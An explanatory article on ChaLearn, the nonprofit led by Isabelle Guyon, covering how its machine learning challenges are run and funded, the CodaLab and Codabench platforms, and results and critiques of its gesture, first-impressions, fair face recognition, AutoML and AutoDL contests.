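# ChaLearn and Isabelle Guyon's machine learning challenges

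## What is ChaLearn, and how does it run a challenge?

ChaLearn is a small Californian nonprofit that organises scientific contests in machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. For each contest, or challenge, the organisers publish a problem, data and a scoring rule, and rank the entries by score when the contest closes. Subjects have ranged from recognising gestures in video to running an electricity grid.

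Isabelle Guyon founded ChaLearn and is its president. She was born in France, took a doctorate in Paris and then spent seven years at AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey. She developed the support vector machine there with Bernhard Boser and Vladimir Vapnik. The method separates two categories of data with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The original paper had more than 11,000 citations by 2020, according to Université Paris-Saclay's profile of her, *Algorithms that learn and classify*. Guyon set up a machine learning consultancy, Clopinet, in California in 1996, took a chair at Paris-Saclay in the mid-2010s and joined Google in 2022. She is now a research director at Google DeepMind.

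Guyon was running contests before ChaLearn existed. In 2003 she and three colleagues ran one on feature selection, which means finding the few inputs that matter among very many. It was for a workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* (Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, 2004) reports that 78 research groups made 1,863 entries over 13 weeks, on five datasets from different fields. More contests followed, and an early ChaLearn workshop page describes the nonprofit as "recently incorporated" to make resources available for them. It was incorporated in 2011, according to both the award biography in BBVA Foundation's *Isabelle Guyon* and Cause IQ, a directory of American nonprofits.

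Guyon gave a third date in *ChaLearn HEP competitions*, a set of slides for physicists from about 2015, where she wrote that ChaLearn "organizes challenges since 2005". She didn't explain the year, and it cannot be the year of incorporation. This is a guess, but she may have been counting from when a single contest became a regular series, since the results of her next well-known contest, on predicting how a program will perform on new data, came out in July 2006.

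### People and money

ChaLearn is a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so its annual returns are public. Civic Intelligence's *Chalearn* reproduces the 2024 return, which Guyon signed in May 2025. The return lists ten unpaid directors and officers, who report a combined seven hours of work a week: two for Guyon, one for the treasurer Kristin Bennett, and half an hour for each of the other eight. ChaLearn has no full-time employees. Most of the labour must therefore come from collaborators whom universities and companies pay.

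ChaLearn's income varies widely from year to year. It was $7,126 in 2016, $4,980 in 2022, $189,000 in 2023 and $192,000 in 2024, and totalled about $1.07 million from 2012 to 2024. When income is low, ChaLearn draws on savings. In 2022 it spent $64,187, about thirteen times its income. Its funding comes from public grants and industry sponsors. ChaLearn's *Main organizers* lists a European Union research network (Pascal2), the US National Science Foundation and the US defence research agency DARPA as supporters of Guyon's challenges since 2003, with prizes from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Disney Research and Texas Instruments.

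ChaLearn spent $163,408 in 2024. Four fifths went to FAIR Universe, a programme with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that runs challenges on systematic errors in particle physics and cosmology, and paid for a doctoral student and a freelance engineer. Another $19,822 went on prizes for a contest in face anti-spoofing, the detection of photographs or masks used to fool a face recognition system. The remaining $11,553 supported a study of whether language models can help authors check their own scientific papers. For one workshop with a total budget of €6,500, ChaLearn asked a sponsor for €2,000.

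Around 2015 ChaLearn was running three to four challenges a year in four tracks: automated machine learning, computer vision, causality and particle physics. It is still active. FAIR Universe ran a contest on the Higgs boson in 2024, then one on weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy images by intervening matter. The lensing contest was part of the NeurIPS 2025 competition track, which selected 18 proposals (NeurIPS, 2025). Three long-time organisers, Pavão, Guyon and Viegas, shared their practical knowledge in an open-access book, *The Science Behind the Contests* (2025). Its chapters then went to a journal for review.

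### From definition to harvest

Guyon divides the work on a challenge into five steps: define, implement, attract, reward and harvest.

To define a challenge, the organisers choose an important problem, a clear objective, a good metric and simple rules, and collect enough good data. In 2003 the objective was to classify the examples correctly while using as few inputs as possible. In *Competitions and Benchmarks Tutorial*, her 2023 NeurIPS slides, Guyon advises organisers to settle on one main scientific question and match its difficulty to the audience. Much of the risk at this stage comes from the data. If a medical dataset includes the treatment each patient received, a program can "predict" the diagnosis from the treatment and learn nothing about the disease. A program that sorts pets into indoor and outdoor animals may be relying on the background of the photograph. An entry can therefore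 win without solving the intended problem, and refining the scoring will not reveal this.

To implement a challenge, the organisers first split the data into three sets. Entrants receive the training set with its answers and use it to build their programs. The organisers keep the answers to the validation set, but they score each entry on it immediately and show the result on a public leaderboard. The test set decides the final ranking, and its scores stay secret until the end. The 2003 contest already worked this way, and entrants learned their test scores at the workshop. The separate test set guards against leaderboard overfitting. People adjust their entries to improve the scores they can see, and after enough adjustments those scores reflect the quirks of the validation examples as well as the quality of the method.

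Organisers must also decide what entrants submit. With result submission, entrants run their programs on their own machines and upload their predictions, which a scoring program compares with the hidden answers. This is cheap to run and lets entrants use any hardware or software, but the organisers cannot check how entrants produced their predictions. With code submission, entrants upload the program itself, and the organisers run it under the same conditions for everybody, on data that entrants need never see. ChaLearn's AutoML challenge, which ran from December 2014 to January 2016, included blind tests in which the submitted code had to learn from unfamiliar datasets with no human intervention. Guyon's tutorial recommends code submission as a guard against cheating, but only 16% of competitions on CodaLab, the hosting platform that her group helps lead, require it, according to the platform's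 own figures.

The third step is to attract entrants. The main tool is the starting kit, a package of sample code and data that lets a newcomer make a valid entry quickly. Tutorials, videos and hackathons also help, as does the promise of somewhere to publish, which matters to academics.

In her slides, Guyon suggests a medium-sized prize pool of about $5,000 to $10,000, split into several prizes, along with travel grants and best paper awards. Some contests offered more. The AutoML challenge had $30,000 in prizes, and a consortium named See.4C ran the contest for a €2 million European Union prize on CodaLab. Aleksandra Kruchinina analysed past CodaLab contests and found little correlation between the prize and the number of participants. The contest with the most participants, more than 5,000, was on outlining liver tumours in medical scans and offered no prize. However, many of these contests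 were part of academic conferences, so the pattern may not hold for people who have no use for a publication.

Harvesting turns a contest into research. A final ranking shows which entry did best, but each entry combines choices about data preparation, model, settings and computing power, and the score does not separate their effects. ChaLearn therefore sends entrants a fact sheet, a questionnaire about their methods, and asks the winners to release their code. The organisers then write an analysis, hold a workshop, edit proceedings and often write a joint paper with the winners. Because only winners are asked to release code, other strong entries may stay private. *AutoML Challenge* reports that the winning team from Freiburg published its software as an open-source tool, while the Intel team, which ran level with it in most phases, used a proprietary system that other researchers could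 read about but not build on.

### How many test examples are enough?

A ranking is worth little if a different draw of test examples would have reversed it. In the tutorial Guyon offers a rule of thumb for classification problems:

n × p = 100

Here n is the number of test examples and p is the error rate the organisers expect of the winner. The test set should be large enough for the winner to make about 100 mistakes.

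If a program errs with probability p on each example, independently, then the error rate measured on n examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For small p this is close to √(p/n). Dividing this by p gives the standard error as a fraction of the error rate, 1/√(np). Guyon asks for one significant digit, meaning an uncertainty of a tenth of the measured value. Setting 1/√(np) equal to 1/10 gives np = 100.

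If the winner is expected to have an error rate of 5%, the rule calls for 2,000 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. If two entries then finish at 5.0% and 5.3%, they differ by 6 mistakes (100 against 106), and the gap is smaller than the standard error of either score. The organisers could trust that order only if the two programs had failed on almost exactly the same examples, apart from the 6 extra mistakes. If the errors were independent, the test set would need about 43,000 examples for a gap of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error.

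The rule sets a minimum test set size, and Guyon labels it the least demanding case. An organiser who wants the same precision at two standard errors, the usual 95% interval, needs np = 400, or 8,000 examples at a 5% error rate. Lower error rates also require larger test sets, and at 1% even the basic rule requires 10,000 examples. The rule covers the precision of a single score, not whether two entries are ranked correctly, so the tutorial also recommends dry runs to check that the ranking stays stable. It recommends two phases as well. The first eliminates everyone who fails to beat the baseline, a simple method that the organisers supply for comparison, and the second allows each remaining participant a single submission.

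By the same arithmetic, a leaderboard can quickly become misleading. Suppose an entrant tests 100 variants of a program on a validation set of 2,000 examples, and each variant has a true error rate of 5%. If the variants err independently, the lowest measured error rate will be around 3.8%, but that variant's error rate on fresh data will be about 5%. Real variants share many of their mistakes, which shrinks the effect. A single final submission on unseen data removes this kind of selection.

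### CodaLab and Codabench

Running a contest this way requires software to receive entries, score them and keep the answers hidden. Microsoft and Stanford University created CodaLab for this purpose in 2013. ChaLearn began helping to develop its competition platform in 2014, and Université Paris-Saclay has led the project under Guyon since 2015. The platform is free and open-source. An organiser uploads a "bundle", a single archive containing the data, documentation, settings and scoring program. Entrants' code runs inside containers, which are sealed software environments that behave the same way on any machine.

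Codabench, CodaLab's successor, opened to all users in 2023. It accepts old CodaLab bundles and adds benchmarks, which are tasks for comparing methods and have no closing date. It also allows inverted contests, in which the organisers fix the programs and participants submit difficult data. Hosting is free, but computing can cost money. Each run on the free public queue is limited to 20 minutes, and organisers of code-submission contests are expected to connect their own machines, which probably helps explain why so few contests require code.

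The handover from CodaLab to Codabench is now complete. Letournel (2026) announced in *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server* that CodaLab had stopped accepting new competitions in September 2025 and stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026. The old site remains open for reading and downloads. Organisers created 519 public competitions on Codabench and 100 on CodaLab in 2025, according to Codabench's newsletter. In 2024 they created 193 on Codabench and 249 on CodaLab, according to CodaLab's newsletter, so the combined total rose by 40%. In 2026 Codabench's counters showed 1,368 public competitions, 70,892 users and 627,296 submissions.

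Most of that activity comes from outside ChaLearn, including from companies, conferences and university courses. A typical CodaLab competition drew between 10 and 100 participants. ChaLearn also does not pay most of the platform's costs. LRI, the Paris-Saclay computing laboratory, estimated that €150,000 had been invested in hardware since 2018, mainly from research contracts and French public institutions, and ChaLearn's 2024 tax return records no spending on the platform that year.

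### The main series

The feature selection contest predates the ChaLearn nonprofit, and the EEG challenge is included because Codabench hosted it. Some of the others ran on Kaggle, a commercial platform that Google owns. Several dates come from the history on CodaLab's website.

| Series | What entrants had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Classify data from as few inputs as possible | NIPS 2003, 78 research groups |
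| Causality | Tell cause from effect in recorded data | Fast Causation Coefficient challenge, on CodaLab |
| Connectomics | Infer which neurons connect from recordings of their activity | Neural Connectomics Challenge, on Kaggle |
| Gestures | Recognise a gesture after seeing one example | One-shot learning contest, 2011–2012 |
| Looking at People | Interpret faces, bodies and actions in images and video | Face anti-spoofing, 2024 |
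| AutoML | Write software that builds models without human help | 2014–2016, more than 500 participants |
| Particle physics | Pick out rare events or reconstruct particle tracks | TrackML, 2018 |
| Power grids | Control a simulated electricity network | Learning to Run a Power Network, from 2019, with the French operator RTE |
| EEG | Decode brain-wave recordings across tasks and people | EEG Foundation Challenge, 2025, 1,220 participants |

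## What did the gesture and Looking at People challenges find?

### Learning a gesture from one example

ChaLearn's first large series tested whether a program could recognise a hand gesture after seeing it once, as people can. DARPA prompted the contest through its Deep Learning programme, according to ChaLearn's *2011/12 Gesture Challenge*. The data came from Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap camera released in 2010 that recorded ordinary colour video and a depth image, which shows how far each point is from the lens.

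The one-example rule had a practical purpose, since people who control a device with gestures may want to choose their own, and few would record hundreds of examples first. *The ChaLearn gesture dataset (CGD 2011)* (Guyon, Athitsos and colleagues, 2014) describes about 54,000 hand and arm gestures in batches of 100. One person performed each batch, using a vocabulary of 8 to 12 gestures such as diving signals or signs for small animals. The program received one labelled example of each gesture and had to identify the rest, which came in sequences of one to five. Entrants could practise on 480 labelled batches, from which their programs could learn how people move. The final batches used vocabularies that appeared nowhere else, so programs could not learn those gestures in advance.

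The organisers scored each sequence by edit distance, the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns the predicted list of gestures into the true one. They added up the distances and divided by the number of true gestures:

score = sum of L(predicted, true) / number of true gestures

For example, L([1 2 4], [3 2]) = 2, because replacing 1 with 3 and deleting 4 gives the true list. The true list has two gestures, so this sequence alone would score 2/2 = 1. The score is like an error rate, so lower is better, but it can exceed 1 if a program reports gestures that never happened. It also penalises a program for misjudging where one gesture ends and the next begins.

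Two rounds took place in 2012. ChaLearn counted 50 competitors in the first and 35 in the second. The usual figure of 85 teams adds these two counts, although some teams entered both rounds. The scores below are for each round's final test set and come from the organisers' survey, *Challenges in multimodal gesture recognition* (Escalera, Athitsos and Guyon, 2016).

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
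| First | 0.0996 (alfnie) | 0.0710 (alfnie) |
| Second | 0.1652 (Pennect) | 0.1098 (Turtle Tamers) |
| Third | 0.1685 (OneMillionMonkeys) | 0.1448 (Joewan) |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.6251 | 0.3172 |
| People | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |

The baseline improved because the organisers replaced simple template matching with a stronger method. For a fair comparison on the same test set, alfnie's first program scored 0.0915 on the second round's data and the second scored 0.0710, so errors fell by a bit over a fifth over the extra months.

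Each final set held about 1,800 gestures to recognise, so the winner of round 2 made roughly 130 errors, enough to satisfy Guyon's n × p = 100 rule. The winner's lead is far too large to be chance, but only about six errors separated second and third place in round 1, so that difference could be.

### The winning method

Alfnie was Alfonso Nieto Castañón, from Spain. His "motion signature" method used only the depth images and was inspired by how the brain processes vision. It resembled a hidden Markov model, which treats a gesture as a series of stages that must be inferred from the images. The standard Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable path through the stages for the whole sequence, identifying in a single calculation which gestures occurred and where each one started. The program ran at close to real time on an ordinary laptop.

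Pennect and Turtle Tamers, the two second-placed teams, also used models of this kind. They described each frame by the directions of its edges and movements, and compared it with frames from the training example. Pennect used colour video alone, while Turtle Tamers added depth. Joewan first cut the video into single gestures and matched each one to its nearest training example, which took more than a day for the final set. All these programs had trouble with static postures and small finger movements. Some entrants in a parallel demonstration contest did better on hand postures, with live systems that, for example, let surgeons rotate 3D medical images without touching anything.

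Escalera, Baró and colleagues (2017) point out in *ChaLearn Looking at People* that no entrant used deep learning, even though the DARPA programme was named after it.

In 2016 the survey still described the winning method as unpublished. Other researchers had to learn about it mainly from the organisers' summaries, which made it harder to build on than the published work. Several lower-ranked teams did publish. The best paper award went to Zonga, a team that finished fifth in round 1 with a score of 0.2303. Its method represented video with tensor geometry and had stayed at the top of the leaderboard for several weeks without any tuning to the task.

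### From gestures to people

The 2013 contest dropped the one-example rule and asked programs to recognise gestures across different people. Twenty-seven people performed 20 Italian gestures a total of 13,858 times. They spoke Italian as they gestured and sometimes added gestures not on the list. The survey's introduction gives 60 teams and an error of 10%, but its detailed results give 54 teams and a winning score of 0.128.

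The recordings included sound, and the top four teams all used it to find where gestures began and ended, so their scores partly reflect audio processing as well as visual gesture recognition. The validation leaderboard could also be a poor guide to the final ranking. Joewan had the best validation score, 0.137, but came 15th of 17 on the test set with 0.838. A gap that large looks more like a failed run than overfitting to the leaderboard, but the survey does not explain it.

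In 2014 the task was gesture spotting, or marking the exact frames in which each gesture occurs. The score was the number of frames that the prediction and the truth shared, divided by the number in either. A deep neural network that combined depth, video and body joints won with 0.850. The runner-up reached 0.834 with a set of much simpler classifiers that took under two hours to train. Other deep networks came fifth, sixth and fifteenth.

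Deep learning took over the series more gradually than the organisers' retrospective suggests. Escalera, Baró and colleagues date its first win to 2013, but the survey lists that year's winner as using a hidden Markov model and nearest-neighbour matching. In both 2014 and 2015, support vector machines with hand-designed motion features won a parallel contest on spotting actions such as hugging and fighting.

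By then the gesture contests had become part of a wider series, Looking at People. Sergio Escalera, a professor at the University of Barcelona and vice-president of ChaLearn, leads the series, and ChaLearn lists Guyon as a co-founder. The organisers thought that programs had reached human level on several Kinect tasks, so they looked for harder ones. In 2015 entrants estimated people's apparent age from photographs and identified cultural events such as Carnival and Oktoberfest. In 2016 they classified smiles and accessories, and predicted from trailers which films would be suitable to watch on an aeroplane. The gesture data also grew to 47,933 gestures in 249 categories.

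### First impressions and job interviews

The most contested task, which began in 2016, was to predict from a short video what strangers would think of someone's personality. The organisers cut more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera into 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, compared pairs of clips and chose which person seemed more friendly, authentic, organised, comfortable or imaginative. These qualities stood for the five traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. The workers also chose which person they would rather invite to a job interview.

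Comparing pairs avoids a familiar problem with ratings, that one person's 7 out of 10 is another's 5. To turn the choices into scores, the organisers used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives every clip a strength, and if two clips have strengths a and b, the probability that a worker prefers the first is

a / (a + b)

The organisers found the strengths that made the workers' actual choices most probable, then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

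These scores measure only apparent personality. Nobody tested the speakers' real personalities or how well they did at work, and the speakers had not made the videos to get a job. Observers agreed more than they would by chance, but not very closely. In *Explaining First Impressions*, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018) asked 12 people to judge the same 100 pairs and measured their disagreement by entropy, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for maximum disagreement. The averages ran from 0.72 for "organised" to 0.85 for "imaginative". In a two-way choice, those values correspond to splits of about 80 to 20 and 72 to 28.

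The two rounds in 2016 were on personality. In 2017, participants had to predict the interview score instead. They also had to provide explanations, on the grounds that a recruiter would want to know why a program recommended someone. Seventy-two participants registered, and four made valid final submissions.

| Entry | Interview score |
|---|---|
| BU-NKU (winner) | 0.9209 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.9162 |
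| PML | 0.9157 |
| ROCHCI | 0.9018 |
| Guessing the average every time | 0.8817 |
| FDMB | 0.8721 |

The winner scored 0.92, but guessing the average for every clip scored 0.88 because most ratings were near the middle. Escalante and colleagues describe the score as one minus a relative error, but by that definition guessing the average would score about zero, so the published figures must be one minus the plain average error. If so, the winner's average error was 0.079, about a third lower than the 0.118 from guessing the average. When the organisers tested the winning system only on whether a clip was above or below average, it was right 77% of the time, against about 50% for chance. A version that used a single frame and no sound was right 71% of the time.

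Even these figures may overstate the programs' performance. About 84% of the test clips came from a video that also supplied a training clip, so programs had often been trained on the same person in the same room. Clips from the same video tended to have similar ratings, so recognising a face or background would have helped. The organisers replied that the clips came from different moments and could look quite different. Keeping each person in only one set would have settled the question.

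Two teams completed the explanation stage, and a jury of experts declared a tie. BU-NKU fed its predicted personality traits into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, and turned the path through the tree into a sentence. In one example, a candidate got an invitation because she seemed agreeable and emotionally stable. The jury gave this system 4.31 out of 5 for clarity. The other team, TUD from Delft, used simple linear models and wrote long reports on features such as word count and facial movement. Its predictions were less accurate and it scored only 3.33 for clarity, but it did better on creativity.

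BU-NKU's explanation covers how the program got from traits to an invitation, but not why it judged a face agreeable, except that the impression came mainly from facial features. Prejudice is most likely to enter at the earlier step, when the program judges traits.

### Bias in the ratings

Escalante and colleagues found bias in their own data. After labelling the speakers by gender and apparent ethnicity, they found that 56.0% of women and 49.5% of men had above-average interview scores. The share was 56.2% for Asian speakers, 53.9% for white speakers and 44.4% for African-American speakers. Women's chances of an above-average score peaked between ages 19 and 24 and then fell, while men's rose steadily with age. The winning program reproduced the pattern for men but moved the peak for women to ages 25–32.

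In *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020), from Escalera's group, went back to the workers' original choices. They found that when a white and an African-American speaker were paired, workers preferred to interview the white speaker 53.0% of the time. After the choices were converted to scores, the white speaker ranked higher in 56.8% of the same pairs and the African-American speaker in 41.4%; the rest were ties. Some increase is expected, because a single choice is noisy and a fitted score averages out much of the noise. But programs train on the scores, so they learn a clearer and more biased version of the workers' preferences. The dataset was also 86% white, which gave programs few examples of anyone else.

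The obvious objection is that a program trained on such ratings automates prejudice, because it learns which people strangers like the look of and presents the result as a measurement. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a broader objection: there is no solid basis for using visual signals in hiring, video and speech analysis often works badly for people with speech or vision impairments, and a system that passes one fairness test may fail elsewhere.

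The organisers reply that they wanted to expose the bias of human assessors. In their "word of caution", Escalante and colleagues say the research should help explain why a biased person disliked a face and denied its owner an interview, and should not lead to systems that do the same. This aim is reasonable, and the organisers served it by publishing the bias analysis and the original choices. The contest was less consistent with it. The same paper suggests that automated screening could help in the early stages of recruitment, and the accuracy score rewarded programs for matching the ratings, including their bias, but not for detecting or removing that bias.

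The 2023 survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* lists the dataset alongside a collection of videos from 810 real job seekers. Jacques Junior and colleagues themselves concluded that the technology was not ready for job interviews or any other decision about people's opportunities.

European law now restricts such uses. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Apparent personality is not the same as emotion, so the ban would not automatically cover a program like BU-NKU's. However, the act classes AI that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Such systems are legal, but their makers will have to manage risks, check the training data for bias and allow for human oversight. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply to recruitment systems from 2 December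 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which would normally include contest entries.

### Fair face recognition

In 2020 the series made bias part of the score. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020) asked entrants to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Because this question has a correct answer, bias is easier to define than it was for first impressions. A program is biased if it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

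The data comprised 152,917 images of 6,139 people, with many more light-skinned men than dark-skinned women. The organisers left the imbalance in place because real datasets often have it. They compared four groups, light- and dark-skinned men and women, in three steps:

1. They sorted the pairs by features that they accepted as legitimate reasons for a difference in accuracy, such as glasses, head pose and age.
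2. Within each combination of features, they measured how far each group's accuracy fell short of the best group's, and averaged the shortfalls for each group.
3. They subtracted the smallest average from the largest to get the bias score.

They did this once for pairs showing the same person and once for pairs showing different people. An entry's rank was the average of its positions on the two bias scores and on accuracy, so bias counted twice as much as accuracy. Entries also had to beat the baseline's accuracy, since a program that gave every pair the same answer would have had no bias. The organisers acknowledged that choosing the legitimate features was an ethical judgement. Because they included age, for example, a program that worked badly for all old people would lose nothing on the bias scores.

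The contest drew 151 participants, and 36 teams reached the final phase. Accuracy here is the probability that a program gives a random matching pair a higher score than a random non-matching pair. The winner, paranoidai, reached an accuracy of 0.99997, compared with 0.859 for the baseline, and cut the bias scores from about 0.06 to below 0.0001. The top teams rebalanced their training data, combined several models or changed the training objective to reduce differences between groups, and no single technique explained their success.

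Small differences between groups remained. Across the ten best entries, programs were most likely to mistake two different people for the same person when both were dark-skinned women, and more likely to miss a true match for light-skinned men. The winning entry did not follow every part of this pattern. Even when the two errors are equally rare, they are not equally serious, because a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion, while a missed match may only mean trying again to unlock a phone.

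The series has continued, with a 2024 contest on face anti-spoofing, which means telling real faces from faked ones. This task also has correct answers that don't depend on a stranger's opinion of the face.

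## What did the AutoML challenges show about automating machine learning?

### Choosing a model without an expert

Anyone who wants to predict something from a table of data must choose a type of model and set its hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in a neural network. The best choices vary by dataset, and experts usually find them through experience and trial and error. In ChaLearn's AutoML challenges, participants had to write software that could make these choices without human help, within a fixed time, on data the participants had never seen.

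The search has two levels. The hyperparameters, θ, come first. Training then finds the model's internal numbers, or parameters, α. The software is looking for

θ* = arg min J₂(θ, α*(θ)), where α*(θ) = arg min J₁(α, θ)

Here "arg min" means the value that gives the smallest result. J₁ is the error on the training examples, and J₂ is the error on examples held back to judge the model. Testing each θ requires a full training run, so a short time limit allows few attempts. Many attempts risk overfitting to the held-back examples, just as entrants can overfit to a leaderboard. The usual precaution is cross-validation, in which the software splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing.

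Guyon and her colleagues had tried a simpler version in 2006, the "model selection game" at the NIPS conference. They gave entrants a toolkit and five datasets, each with two categories to tell apart, and asked for the best combination of data preparation, model and settings. The winner invented a variant of cross-validation. The organisers concluded that cross-validation worked well and that the field needed faster ways to search. Entrants in 2006 submitted the design of a model, whereas the AutoML challenge asked for software that could find one.

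### Six rounds, 30 datasets

The schedule on ChaLearn's challenge page runs from December 2014 to a final blind test in May 2016. More than 600 people took part. Each of the six rounds had five datasets, from fields such as medicine, energy, advertising and finance. The organisers had already turned images, text and sound into tables of numbers, and they disguised many datasets so that participants could not use knowledge of the subject. After a practice round, programs had 20 minutes per dataset.

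Tuning phases alternated with blind tests. During a tuning phase, entrants could work on the current datasets for weeks on their own computers, by hand if they liked. The organisers then ran each entrant's latest code, unchanged, on the next round's datasets. *A brief Review of the ChaLearn AutoML Challenge* (Guyon, Chaabane and colleagues, 2016) reports the results on a scale where 0 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect.

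| Round | New difficulty | Blind-test winner | Hand-tuned winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two categories | 0.640 | 0.748 |
| 2 | More than two categories | 0.432 | 0.518 |
| 3 | Large, sparse datasets | 0.090 | 0.807 |
| 4 | Quantities as well as categories | 0.388 | 0.524 |
| 5 | Datasets new to the field | 0.528 | No tuning phase |

These scores are averages over five datasets, but the organisers ranked entries by their average position. In round 5, the runner-up had a slightly higher average score (0.538) than the winner.

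In rounds 1, 2 and 4, the top three hand-tuned entries scored 15%, 35% and 31% higher than the top three blind entries, which were fully automatic. Guyon took the gap as a sign that the automatic programs could still improve. Some of the gap came from computing power, since entrants who tuned by hand could use bigger machines for longer. When the organisers later let the winning program run past 20 minutes, its score rose by no more than a fifth on about half the datasets but more than doubled on some others.

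In Round 3, many programs ran out of time or memory because they expanded sparse datasets into full tables. Sparse data consist mostly of zeros, so a computer can store them compactly by recording only the other values. Only one entrant, Damir Jajetic, had a program that worked in the blind test. The data were not especially hard to learn from, and once people could adjust their code, the top three averaged 0.78. The organisers increased the memory on their servers from 24 to 56 gigabytes. They concluded that most methods sometimes fail to return any answer, and counted this among the main lessons of the series.

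Leaderboard overfitting was a smaller problem. The organisers compared entrants' validation scores with their test scores and found no significant overfitting apart from a few outliers. About a third of the teams that answered a survey had chosen their models by leaderboard score alone, but the validation sets were mostly large enough for this to do little harm.

### How auto-sklearn worked

The overall winner, with three of the five blind tests, was a team from Freiburg led by Frank Hutter. Its program, auto-sklearn, searches among the models in scikit-learn, a free library of standard machine learning methods. It works in three steps:

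1. It measures properties of the new dataset, such as the number of categories and how unevenly the values are spread. It then finds similar datasets in OpenML, a public collection, and begins with the settings that worked best on those.
2. It runs a Bayesian search. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict how well untried settings will score and how uncertain each prediction is. The program tries settings that look promising or uncertain, then updates the predictions.
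3. It combines the models it has trained into an ensemble, a group whose members vote. At each step it adds the model that most improves the group's predictions on held-back data. A model can join several times, which gives it more votes.

Auto-sklearn also skips any model that crashes or runs out of time, so it nearly always returns something.

It's less clear that this was the best design. A team from Intel used only one kind of model, decision trees built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Intel kept its code private, so it could not compete in the blind tests. In results that Guyon and colleagues later tabulated for all 30 datasets, Intel scored higher than Freiburg on 22, lower on seven and the same on one. The organisers could not compare how much computing each team had used. Freiburg's victory therefore shows that auto-sklearn was the strongest of the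 programs that entrants were willing to hand over, but does not settle whether a search needs many kinds of model.

Part of auto-sklearn's advantage also came from fitting its predictions to each dataset's scoring rule. When the organisers rescored the results with two common measures, the winning method usually did no better than simple models.

After the challenge, the organisers invited people to beat auto-sklearn by choosing scikit-learn models and settings by hand. Nobody succeeded, not even auto-sklearn's designers. This is good evidence that the search worked, but this test used only one dataset, Madeline. Guyon, Sun-Hosoya and colleagues explain in *Analysis of the AutoML Challenge series 2015-2018 Appendix* that Madeline is an artificial dataset made of clusters of points at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and that 92% of its columns are irrelevant. People therefore had no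 subject knowledge to draw on, and a program can test combinations much faster than they can.

### Did the starting kit choose the winners?

A shorter contest in 2018 attracted nearly 300 people in four months. Entrants practised on five datasets, and the organisers then ran their code on five new ones, using smaller machines than before. The new data were also harder, and in one dataset one category was about a thousand times rarer than the other. Scores fell slightly, and several programs did not finish in time. Freiburg won again with an improved auto-sklearn.

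By then the organisers had begun to worry about their own influence. A starting kit can lead teams to submit variations on the organisers' approach instead of trying different ones. Theirs used scikit-learn and combined models into ensembles, as did most entries. In the first challenge, 82% of the teams surveyed wrote in Python, the kit's language. In 2018 most teams built on either the kit or Freiburg's published code.

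The kit probably wasn't the reason everyone used ensembles. Intel used them too, with its own software, and had done well in Guyon's contests since 2003. The kit more plausibly affected the choice of library, and its flaws spread along with its strengths. Guyon and colleagues traced the memory problems from round 3 partly to inefficient code for reading sparse data, and the sample code they had supplied also used a lot of memory.

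### AutoDL and the value of a quick answer

The first challenges left out much of the work of deep learning, because entrants never saw raw images or sound. In 2019 ChaLearn, Google and the Chinese company 4Paradigm started a new series, AutoDL, which provided data in nearly its original form. Liu, Pavao and colleagues (2022) analyse it in *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019*. The series used 66 datasets: 17 of images, 10 of video, 16 of text, 16 of speech or other time series, and 7 of tabular data. One contest covered images, one covered images and video, one covered text, one covered speech, and a fifth combined all the data types. The first contest drew 102 teams. For the last, the paper gives 28 teams in one place and 54 in another.

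Programs again had 20 minutes per dataset, now with a graphics processor, the type of chip that deep learning relies on. They could update their predictions as often as they liked, and the score rewarded being right early. It was the area under the learning curve:

ALC = [1 / log(1 + T/t₀)] ∫ s(t) / (t + t₀) dt, from t = 0 to T

Here s(t) is the quality of the latest predictions at time t, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. T is the time limit, 1,200 seconds, and t₀ is 60 seconds. Dividing by t + t₀ makes early seconds count for more, and the factor in front scales the result so that perfect predictions from the start score 1.

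Suppose one program has no predictions for the first minute and then holds a steady 0.8. Its score is

0.8 × log(1260/120) / log(21) ≈ 0.62

A slower program reaches 0.9 but has nothing to offer until 600 seconds. It scores

0.9 × log(1260/660) / log(21) ≈ 0.19

The slower program ends up more accurate but gets less than a third of the score. Even perfect predictions from that point would earn only 0.21. The first minute makes up 5% of the time but 23% of the available score. If every second counted equally, the two programs would get 0.76 and 0.45.

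This metric suits someone who needs a usable answer quickly, but it rewards skills that have little to do with learning. The winning team, DeepWisdom, got much of its advantage from loading data faster. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the metric made good engineering hard to separate from good algorithms, and they considered measuring progress by the number of examples or calculations instead of by time. The ranking of the leading teams barely changed when the organisers varied t₀.

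The leading teams relied on pre-trained networks for most types of data. For images, video and speech, they took networks already trained on large collections and adjusted them to the new data. For text, they often used BERT, a language model from Google. When the DeepWisdom team switched off its pre-trained models and the settings it had prepared in advance, its scores fell sharply. For tables, teams mostly used classical methods such as decision trees.

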